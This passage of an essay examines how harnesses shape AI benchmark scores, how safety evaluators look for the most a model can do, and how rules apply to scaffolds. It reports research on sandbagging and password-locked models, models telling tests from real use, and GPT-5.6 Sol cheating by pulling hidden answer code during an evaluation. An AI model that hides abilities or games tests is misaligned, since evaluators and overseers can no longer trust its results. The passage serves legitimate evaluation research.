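The reversal in the invented table has a close match among leading models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added Claude in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT in OpenAI's Codex. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored as follows:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Claude's lead (points) |
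|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | 7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | −30.2 |

Claude scores higher than GPT in OpenHands, but GPT scores twice as high as Claude in PI, so someone who tests in only one harness will reach a conclusion that the other contradicts. If we apply the split to these two harnesses alone, the interaction between model and harness makes up about two thirds of the variation. This figure includes run-to-run noise, because each task had only one scored run.

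The reversal in OpenHands, where Claude leads by 36 tasks to 31, could easily be luck. If task outcomes were independent with these success rates, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.6 tasks. Luck is a much less likely explanation for how the gap between the two models changes from OpenHands to PI, because that change is 24 tasks, about three times its standard error. The data are therefore strong evidence that the harness affects the gap between the models, but weak evidence that Claude is really ahead in any of the four harnesses.

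Li and colleagues read the run records to find out why the pairs differ. PI's shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs got stuck in a command that never returned. GPT did well in PI partly because it set its own time limits on most commands. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This happened 48 times with Kimi K3, which sent an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. That harness lets a model continue when it reaches the output limit in the middle of a turn, whereas PI ends the run.

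These comparisons also include some other differences. OpenJiuwen is a framework without a ready-made coding agent, so the team assembled one. On two of the benchmarks, this agent told the model how much time was left, which could explain part of Kimi's advantage there. All the harnesses requested "high" reasoning effort, but the team notes that this setting may not produce the same amount of thinking in each.

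A company's own harness was not reliably the best for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, and Codex never gave GPT its highest. Cost didn't predict scores either. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored 8 points lower.

### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

If a scaffold mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, it should matter less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on programming tasks with two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line, while OpenCode is a full product with many built-in tools.

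The idea held for the repair of reported bugs, at least among the Qwen models. OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 percentage points (18 of 300 problems) for the weakest model to 2.7 points (8 problems) for the strongest. Older results from a public leaderboard show the same pattern. The harness OpenHands scored 13.6 points more than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points more with Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger model leaves less room for improvement, but this explains only part of the drop, because OpenHands solved 29 percent of the problems mini-SWE-agent had missed with the older model and only 16 percent with the newer one. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped those in the middle but did little for the weakest or the strongest. The strongest scored 34.3 percent with it and 33.7 percent without it.

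The pattern was reversed on two other benchmarks, one in which the agent writes a whole program from scratch and one with open-ended tasks that use an existing code repository. Only the stronger models could use OpenCode well enough to benefit from it. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score for writing programs from 42.9 to 51.7 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine, which recent models may also have practised in training. Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve therefore depends on the task.

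The same component can help on one task and hurt on another. Summaries of old history helped GPT-5.6 Sol in the ARC games. In the medical study, removing the summaries from a browser task cut one model's score from 0.44 to about 0.05, because the history no longer fitted into the input in 67 of 72 runs. But when Hu and colleagues added history compression to mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max lost 4.9 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 3.9. They think the summaries dropped exact requirements that the models needed later to write the program.

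### Matching published scores with a simple agent

A company that reports a high score may have used an elaborate private scaffold. Outsiders can test how much the scaffold matters by trying to reach the same score with a simple one. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon did this with their own simple agent on four benchmarks, three for software engineering and one for command-line work. They ran each model five times. Of 66 published scores, 44 fell within the simple agent's 95 percent confidence interval and 17 fell below it, so the agent matched or beat 61.

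Four of the five scores it failed to reach were on SWE-Bench-Pro. The public test environments for that benchmark contain later versions of the code, where an agent can find the fix. The team estimates that this leak can inflate a score by up to 6.9 percent, so some of the published scores may have been too high.

The agent is simple, but the team adapted it to each family of models. They told Claude to aim for a set number of tool calls, such as 50 or more. Gemini and Grok often responded to that instruction by making empty calls until they reached the number, so the team told them only to use tools as much as possible. GPT models got the file-editing command they tend to use, and Grok got files without line numbers because it confused the numbers with the text. The result shows that a small, well-fitted scaffold can do as well as whatever the companies used. We can't conclude from this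 that scaffolds hardly matter, because the result doesn't show how the models would do in a badly fitted one.

On the smaller tests, scores can also count as matching when they differ by several points. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, so five runs give 445 attempts and a 95 percent confidence interval of almost 5 points either way. Gupta and colleagues found that memory limits, time limits and server speed could each move scores on that benchmark by 5 to 10 points, as large as many of the differences between scaffolds.

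### Models that learn their training scaffold

Models may work better with particular commands and formats because they were trained with them. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to operate simple web pages. The harness described each page in a block of text with labelled fields, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. After training, the model completed 85.0 percent of new tasks. When the researchers reversed the order of the fields without changing their contents, its success rate fell to 19.2 percent, although the best action in every situation stayed the same.

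They describe the result with an equation:

$$J = C - M.$$

$C$ is the ceiling, the best result that any model could achieve in the harness. $M$ is the mismatch, or how much the actual model loses by choosing worse actions than the best possible model would. $J$ is the result that remains. It includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, so it can be negative. With the original order of fields, the equation is $0.423 = 0.438 - 0.015$. Reversing the order leaves the ceiling unchanged but makes the mismatch over thirty times larger, which gives $-0.046 = 0.438 - 0.484$.

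A comparison of harnesses with a fixed model can favour the familiar harness over the better one. In one experiment, a trained model did worse at first in a new harness that let it make two clicks at once. After further training there, it did better than a copy given the same amount of extra training in the old harness.

These results bear on the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning, which the Standard harness removes, so a low score there may partly measure a mismatch between model and harness. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model that fails only when the fields are reversed still has the capability, because the same weights succeed under another condition. But familiarity with a harness can't fully explain the scores. OpenAI presumably knows Codex better than PI or openJiuwen, yet GPT did better in one of those two than in Codex on every benchmark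 Li and colleagues used.

### An agent that hardly uses its model

At the other extreme, a scaffold can do so much that the language model barely matters. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, took an agent for a version of Battleship apart. The agent had 40 shots and could ask up to 15 questions about where the ships were, but some of the information it received was wrong. The researchers started with a program that only estimated the ships' positions and added one layer at a time. Each version played 54 games:

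| Version of the agent | Share of turns with a language model call (%) | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of the ships' positions | 0 | 27 |
| With planning of shots and questions | 0 | 40 |
| With rules for revising the plan | 0 | 30 |
| With a language model for some revisions | 4.3 | 29 |

The planning program added 13 wins without any call to a language model. The confidence intervals of the first two versions overlap slightly, at 37.1 to 62.9 percent and 61.1 to 83.9 percent, although Jung and Son say they don't. Intervals can overlap a little when a difference is real. A direct test of 27 wins against 40 gives a probability of about 0.01 that chance alone would produce such a gap, if the games were independent.

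The drop from 40 wins to 30 is harder to interpret because the researchers also changed the rules for asking questions when they added the revision layer. The language model was small and could act only when the program was unsure. Battleship also suits ordinary probability calculations. GPT-5-mini made every decision itself and won 42 of 54 games, so a language model can play this game well without the program.

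If someone entered the final version of the agent in a competition under the name of its language model, people would credit the model with a score to which it contributed almost nothing. The researchers had to remove the layers to discover this, because the score alone doesn't show how much the model contributed.

### One name for several systems

Leaderboards often give the whole system the model's name. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, opens with two scores on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5 scored 41.4 percent, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which the paper describes as the same model with tools and parallel computation, scored 57.2 percent. Both appear on leaderboards as "GPT-5.5". The paper argues that the 15.8-point difference comes from how the system is put together and shouldn't count as an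 improvement in the model.

Pro adds both tools and parallel work, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. Grok 4's scores on the same exam are a little more informative, because they rose by 13.2 points with tools and by another 5.8 with several agents.

The paper sorts systems into four levels by the complexity of their inference. It also reports a pilot audit of 26 leaderboard entries on 11 benchmarks, in which undisclosed components were pervasive. The audit is enough to show that the problem exists on well-known tests, but it covers too few entries per benchmark to give a reliable rate for the field. The paper proposes a minimum reporting standard in which scores are normalised for the computation used.

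Normalising for computation would help with systems like GPT-5.5 Pro, which make more attempts or run for longer, but it would not have explained Astra's two scores. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,100, and 98.6 percent with the adapter, at a cost of about $17,300. Because the higher-scoring run was also cheaper, adjusting for cost would make the gap look even larger. To interpret the scores, a reader also has to know what information the harness let the model retain.

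Even correctly labelled scores may not be fairly comparable. Strands Agents, the Amazon project behind an open-source kit for building agents, announced that Claude Opus 5 had scored 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the project's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two figures are comparable only if they come from the same games, because anyone can tune a harness to the public ones. If the claim holds up on games the developers hadn't seen, much of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra on this benchmark would come from the harness.

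### What outsiders can learn about closed models

All the studies of Claude and GPT have another limit. A researcher who sends a request to a company's server doesn't reach the bare network $M_\theta$. In the notation used earlier, what the researcher tests is

$$S_{\text{outer}}\big[\,S_{\text{inner}}[M_\theta]\,\big],$$

where $S_{\text{inner}}$ is whatever software the company runs on its own servers and $S_{\text{outer}}$ is the researcher's harness. The researcher can change the outer scaffold at will, but can't remove the inner one or, in most cases, see what it does. ARC Prize, for example, passed Astra's reasoning from one request to the next with the Provider Adapter without being able to read it.

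A substantial part of the scaffold may sit inside what a study treats as the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, but allows the "model" to be several models with different strengths and costs. If a company's server sends easy requests to one network and difficult ones to another, a study of harnesses will treat them as a single model. The "model effect" it calculates will include the effect of the company's routing software.

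Not knowing what software OpenAI runs around the weights affects some conclusions more than others. If GPT-6 Astra scores 49 percent in OpenHands and 60 percent in PI, with the same settings on OpenAI's side, an outsider can still conclude that the outer harness affects the service's score. But if next year's version scores 10 points more in the same outer harness, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI trained better weights or improved the software around them. A poor score is similarly ambiguous, because the inner software may have cut off the reasoning or blocked a request.

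Researchers can rule out much of this by using models with open weights. Wang and colleagues ran every model on their own machines and recorded every call, so they knew that each call went to one network with one set of weights. This meant testing models with 26 to 120 billion parameters rather than the strongest ones available. It is uncertain whether their split of 58, 12, 12 and 18 percent would be the same for Claude or GPT. Only the companies that make those models could repeat the experiment with their weights and no inner scaffold.

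### The case for scoring whole systems

Most people who use these products have no reason to care how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the harness. A hospital that buys a model with a harness to process insurance denials needs to know whether the combination works. A score for the model in a bare research harness could mislead it, just as a low score in the Standard harness would mislead someone who wants to know how GPT-5.6 Sol will behave in ChatGPT. OpenAI makes this argument when it recommends testing with its product settings. There may also be no single part of a score that belongs to the model, so one could conclude that only the whole system is worth measuring.

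Developers also have a commercial reason to keep the details of how their systems are put together private. If a company spent a year working out how to combine parallel attempts, a full description would let competitors copy the method within weeks. Some secrecy may even be good for testing, because a company that had to publish every detail might submit a simplified system that nobody can buy.

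These are good reasons to publish scores for whole systems, but they don't justify printing such a score under the model's name. Buyers of a complete system still need to know which system earned the score, and many customers buy only a part, such as programmers who pay for access to a model and write their own harness. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the choice of harness could lower Claude's score on command-line tasks by 27 points. Researchers who want to know whether a year's progress came from better training or better software also need scores in which only one of the two has changed.

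A company can keep most of its methods secret and still state whether the system had tools, made several attempts or kept its reasoning between steps. OpenAI could report 57.2 percent for GPT-5.5 Pro without revealing how it combines work done in parallel, and a customer who buys Pro would know roughly what to expect. But a programmer who sees that figure labeled "GPT-5.5" and pays for GPT-5.5 will get the system that scored 41.4 percent.

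## Which capability safety evaluations and laws measure

A programmer who pays for GPT-5.5 wants to know how well it usually works in their harness, while a safety evaluator wants to know the most that anyone could get it to do, including people with better harnesses and more money. If a model can carry out a cyberattack in one scaffold out of fifty, the programmer can ignore this, but the evaluator can't, because an attacker needs only one scaffold that works.

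In the earlier notation, let $\mathcal{A}$ contain every combination of a scaffold $S$ and weights $\theta'$ that an attacker could build from the released model, and let $s$ be the score on a dangerous task. The evaluator wants the highest score in $\mathcal{A}$ but can measure only the setups they try, such as $S_0$:

$$s(S_0[M_\theta]) \le \max_{(S,\theta') \in \mathcal{A}} s(S[M_{\theta'}]).$$

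If the attacker could also build $S_0$, the evaluator's score is a lower bound on what the attacker could reach. A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed in that setup. The score can still be too high, such as when the model has memorised the answers. The size of $\mathcal{A}$ depends on how the company releases the model. Customers who use it through the company's servers can change the prompt and the scaffold, while people who download or steal the weights can also retrain the model.

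### How evaluators search for the upper limit

Evaluators usually start with better prompts and tools. The example guidelines from METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ask at least for step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way to manage long tasks. The evaluators then improve the scaffold on one set of tasks and run the final test on another. METR also asks them to sort the remaining failures into three kinds:

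- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly every task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. The evaluators fix it and run the task again, or count the run as a success.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, for example when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept. The evaluators try to reduce such failures on the practice tasks but let them stand in the final test.
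- A tradeoff has a fix that may do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but on another task the checking may be what saves it.

METR classes ethical refusals as spurious failures because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them, though a buyer would count them as real failures. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups.

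Refusals and faulty tools are a practical problem for safety evaluations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found both when it analysed 6,390 records of test runs for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Companies can give evaluators a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

Evaluators also have to decide how much computation to allow. One AISI test is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of a larger budget depends on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 12 points across six models. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising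 it from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers and gave credit if any was right. This scoring suits an attacker who can see whether an attempt worked. Scores fell on most of the benchmarks when the team counted only the first or last answer from models that got no feedback, which is closer to ordinary use.

AISI's guidance on elicitation, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, recommends a baseline, a pilot study and a record of negative results. It also suggests using different levels of effort to represent attackers with different skills and computing power. A test with a small budget and simple prompts can therefore provide evidence about what amateurs could do with a model, even if it provides little about what a well-funded state could do.

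The last step is to add a safety margin for later improvements. In a companion report, METR (2024) tried to estimate how large this margin should be, using agents built on successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes tests that replace the people and models a developer doesn't trust with adversaries at least as dangerous. These tests can give an upper limit on risk while the deployment stays the same. But scaffolds and post-training methods improve after a release, and a developer probably can't build a stand-in for all the machine-learning researchers who may work on an open model. For that case, Redwood Research recommends forecasting and monitoring improvements.

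### Gains without retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much such improvements had added up to then. If a model trained with computation $C$ performs as well after an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with $C'$, the compute-equivalent gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so on those benchmarks the tools improved performance by at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

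| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
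| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5. The researchers ran no experiments and took their figures from other papers, so they had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also apply only to particular tasks, so the figure of 3,900 doesn't mean InstructGPT was thousands of times better in general. It probably reflects how rarely a base model even attempts to follow an instruction.

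The multipliers can't simply be applied to a current model. Reasoning models already write out their steps, and developers often train them to use tools, so their scores include those gains. Davidson and colleagues drew the more lasting conclusion that companies may need a "safety buffer", meaning protections that start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

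An evaluator who gets a low score usually can't tell how much ability the elicitation missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well elicitation works in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities. They fine-tuned models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

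Fine-tuning without the password worked well when the researchers had good demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the model can learn much less from a single letter than from a whole program.

When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the level with the password, however many demonstrations the team used. This matters if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of everyone who could write demonstrations for it. Reinforcement learning could still recover most of the performance if the researchers could recognise good answers and started from passable demonstrations.

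Like Harding and Sharadin, Greenblatt and colleagues exclude prompts that themselves supply the capability, such as a French–English dictionary in a translation test. Their experiments also leave out gains from tools, scaffolds and long training runs, so they cover only part of the search for an upper limit on capability.

A model that conceals its abilities during a test is sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team supplied five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a second team tried to identify which ones. After 160 hours of work without training the models, the second team had classified only one correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labelled all three of the others as sandbagging. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

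Training was much better at recovering the hidden performance than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for estimating an upper limit on capability, because the higher score counts whatever the reason for the lower one.

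Training on demonstrations from tasks where the models weren't sandbagging did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking one ability could unlock others, even those locked with different passwords, but their demonstrations came from locked tasks. Demonstrations that match what a model already does may not train it to stop sandbagging on other tasks.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal activations recovered as much hidden capability as fine-tuning did on eleven password-locked models, although an earlier comparison had found that such steering failed. It also cites an argument that changing weights or activations gives something closer to an upper bound on capability than prompting does. But the result is still only the best one team achieved, and another might do better.

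All three papers use models trained to hide abilities according to a fairly simple rule. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities could be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. Evaluators may already face a related problem, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

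### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the probability is one half. A horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 11 hours, only that it has an even chance on tasks that take people that long.

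In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had provided the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer refusals. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with such runs:

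| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the estimate tries to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How often the model succeeds by permitted means |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How often it succeeds when it doesn't cheat |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How often it gets a passing score by any means |

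The last column is my reading. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which could understate Sol's ability, because a model that copies an answer might have been able to work it out. Harding and Sharadin's definition would exclude the cheating runs because they weren't attempts at the task. But the resulting estimate is very uncertain, with an interval that extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Excluding those runs would also overstate Sol's ability if it cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve.

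METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Without the cheating runs, it had no data for several informative long tasks, and only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, according to METR's description of the suite (2026). An estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond the range where METR trusts the suite. The results also depend on whether the testers notice the cheating, and METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often the model cheats.

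METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment may be reasonable, but the test did not measure an upper limit on Sol's capability.

Time horizons also depend on the budget. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon for the best models, measured at an 80 percent success rate instead of METR's 50, rose from about 2 hours to about 14. A METR post from July 2026 therefore treats ability as a function $s_A(x)$, the score an agent reaches after spending $x$. One score is enough if the curve flattens early, but if it keeps rising, evaluators need a measure that accounts for spending, such as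 the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money.

### What the rules attach to

A new scaffold can raise a model's dangerous capability without changing its weights, so it matters whether the rules would require a new assessment.

| Rule | What it attaches to | Does a new scaffold on old weights trigger a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models and systems, with separate duties | Not by itself as a new model, though the system may have duties of its own |
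| European Commission guidelines on modified models (2025) | The computation used to modify a model | No, because a scaffold involves no training |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Models, including how people use them | Yes, if it materially changes the model's capabilities or risks |
| California's SB 53 | Models above a threshold of training computation | Probably not, unless it counts as a substantial modification |
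| New York's RAISE Act | Models above a threshold of training computation | Probably not |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Models, agentic systems and major changes in deployment | Yes, if the increase in capability is large enough |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 version | Models and accumulated improvements to them | Eventually |

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays generality, can perform many different tasks, and can be built into other systems. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. According to the Act's recitals, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. This is close to Shanahan's distinction between a bare-bones model and the applications built around it.

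The EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with "systemic risk" and presumes such risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A model trained with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations is below that threshold. With an enhancement equivalent to five times the training computation, it would perform on some tasks like an unenhanced model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the threshold. The enhancement would not trigger the presumption, although the Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk.

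Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold excludes scaffolds and most fine-tuning, since Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. The voluntary Code of Practice goes further. It calls for providers to match the effort that misusers would put into elicitation, and to update their reports when capabilities change materially, for example through new tools or more computation while answering.

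California and New York both use a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers post-training but not the code around the model. A developer there must publish a report before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The natural reading is that a new scaffold doesn't change the model, though somebody could argue that a powerful one amounts to a substantial modification.

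OpenAI's framework comes closest to assessing whole systems. Version 2, which METR used for Sol, covers agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, and requires tests with the best available scaffolds and with model versions that rarely refuse. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training computation, or once six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. A scaffold could count towards those improvements without immediately triggering an assessment. Anthropic has since replaced that policy with one based on regular risk reports.

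Evaluators also have to decide when an old result still applies. METR relied partly on its earlier evaluation of GPT-5 when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement. One reason was that the model's "affordances", which would normally include its tools, had not changed in any risk-critical way.

### Restricting models or systems

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) argues that restricting models is necessary but not sufficient. Its example is a program that finds software weaknesses using a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. As with the Battleship agent, most of the program's success came from software other than the model. The complete program found all nine weaknesses that the researchers had planted. Without the hand-built components, the model found none that a crash test could confirm, although it cited the right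 line of code for two.

A rule based on training computation would never cover this model. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would need about 1,400 trillion training tokens to reach $10^{25}$ operations, about fifty times as many as large models use. Riegler and colleagues therefore want the duty of assessing a system to fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. In their case, this is the person who builds the harness, and they argue that the AI Act's roles of provider, deployer, distributor and importer don't clearly cover that person.

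The gap may be narrower than they suggest, because the Act uses the term "downstream provider" for someone who supplies an AI system that integrates a model. A company that sells a harness together with a model therefore probably already has a role under the Act. It may have no duty to measure dangerous capabilities, though, since the model's provider is responsible for the systemic risk evaluations. The Act's treatment of someone who publishes only the harness code, for others to connect to a model of their choice, is less clear.

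One reply is that governments should regulate weights because they can control them. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and a company that keeps its weights on its own servers can cut off access. In June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers until the government lifted the directive at the end of the month. No agency could withdraw a scaffold this way once thousands of people had copied its code. Davidson and colleagues' findings support both sides, because many people can afford to develop enhancements, which makes enhancements important to assess but hard to restrict.

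Which argument is stronger depends on which part of the system supplies the dangerous ability. Restricting a leading model works if the same scaffold does much worse with the models that remain available. It achieves little if hand-built software supplies most of the ability and a small open model is enough, as in Riegler and colleagues' experiment. Evaluators can test this by running the scaffold with the restricted model, with the best open model and, where possible, with no model.

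## Whether language models make scientific discoveries

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, a PhD student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, claimed that LLMs had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, thought this might be wrong and asked readers for an example of an insight that helped a real project and apparently wasn't in the training data.

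Demski started with a rumour. A chemist couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work and found nothing about it online. An LLM gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change to the setup, which fixed it. Even with the answer in hand, the chemist couldn't find anyone who had published the idea. Readers added other cases:

- The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that OpenAI's o1-pro had come up with a novel idea for cancer immunotherapy. Nobody in the discussion knew whether it worked, and one reader warned that Unutmaz was an enthusiastic early tester for OpenAI.
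- Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, gave a team of biologists five of them. One matched a finding that the team had verified but not published. Another reader then found that the team had published a related result and had given it to the system.
- Three mathematicians, Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, credited LLMs with a conjecture and with a more elegant proof of it than their own. They had picked that proof out from many wrong ones.
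- FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, used an LLM to write millions of programs, a few of which constructed a larger "cap set" than anyone had found before.

Wyeth's criterion was "conceptual knowledge production", but he also said a proof of any open conjecture would count unless someone had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. The Ghrist paper changed his mind only slightly, because the authors had already proved the result themselves.

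A single genuine example is enough to show that an LLM has produced an insight, even if it got lucky. Showing that LLMs produce insights reliably also requires counting the failures. Demski heard about the chemist because the suggestion worked, and people rarely tell stories about useless suggestions. Reliability also requires recognising a good idea among bad ones. UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks tokens at random, would eventually write a correct proof but could not distinguish it from the incorrect ones.

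By late 2025 Wyeth had four reasons for discounting reports of LLM proofs:

- The model only wrote code to check cases or improve a bound.
- An expert spent so long working with the model that it wasn't clear which of them was driving the proof.
- The result wasn't new, or people immediately improved it or proved it independently.
- Nobody seemed to care about it.

An episode from October 2025 fits the third reason. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of these problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

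### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a result that most of Wyeth's objections don't fit. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number, $u(n)$, grows only barely faster than $n$. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with

$$u(n) \ge n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

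for arbitrarily large $n$ and a fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero.

The proof was an 18-page argument in ordinary mathematical prose, so the model had done more than enumerate cases. According to EPRINC (2026), an energy research group, the model received a precise statement of the problem and no research directions, and it worked for about 32 hours at a cost of roughly $1,000. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called the proof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

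Part of Wyeth's third objection does apply, because the number theorist Will Sawin soon improved the bound to $\varepsilon > 0.014$. Wyeth found quick improvements suspicious, presumably because they suggest that a problem was easy and neglected. But this problem had been famous for decades, and mathematicians often improve a new result within weeks once they know which method works. Wyeth's claim of February 2025 no longer holds by his own criterion of an open conjecture that nobody had constructed for the purpose.

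In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that was more than fifty years old, using a prompt that included an instruction not to give up (Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). The same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In August OpenAI published ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra, and in September it published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude as collaborator, which would be more important than all of these results if it holds up.

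### Whether discovery has sped up

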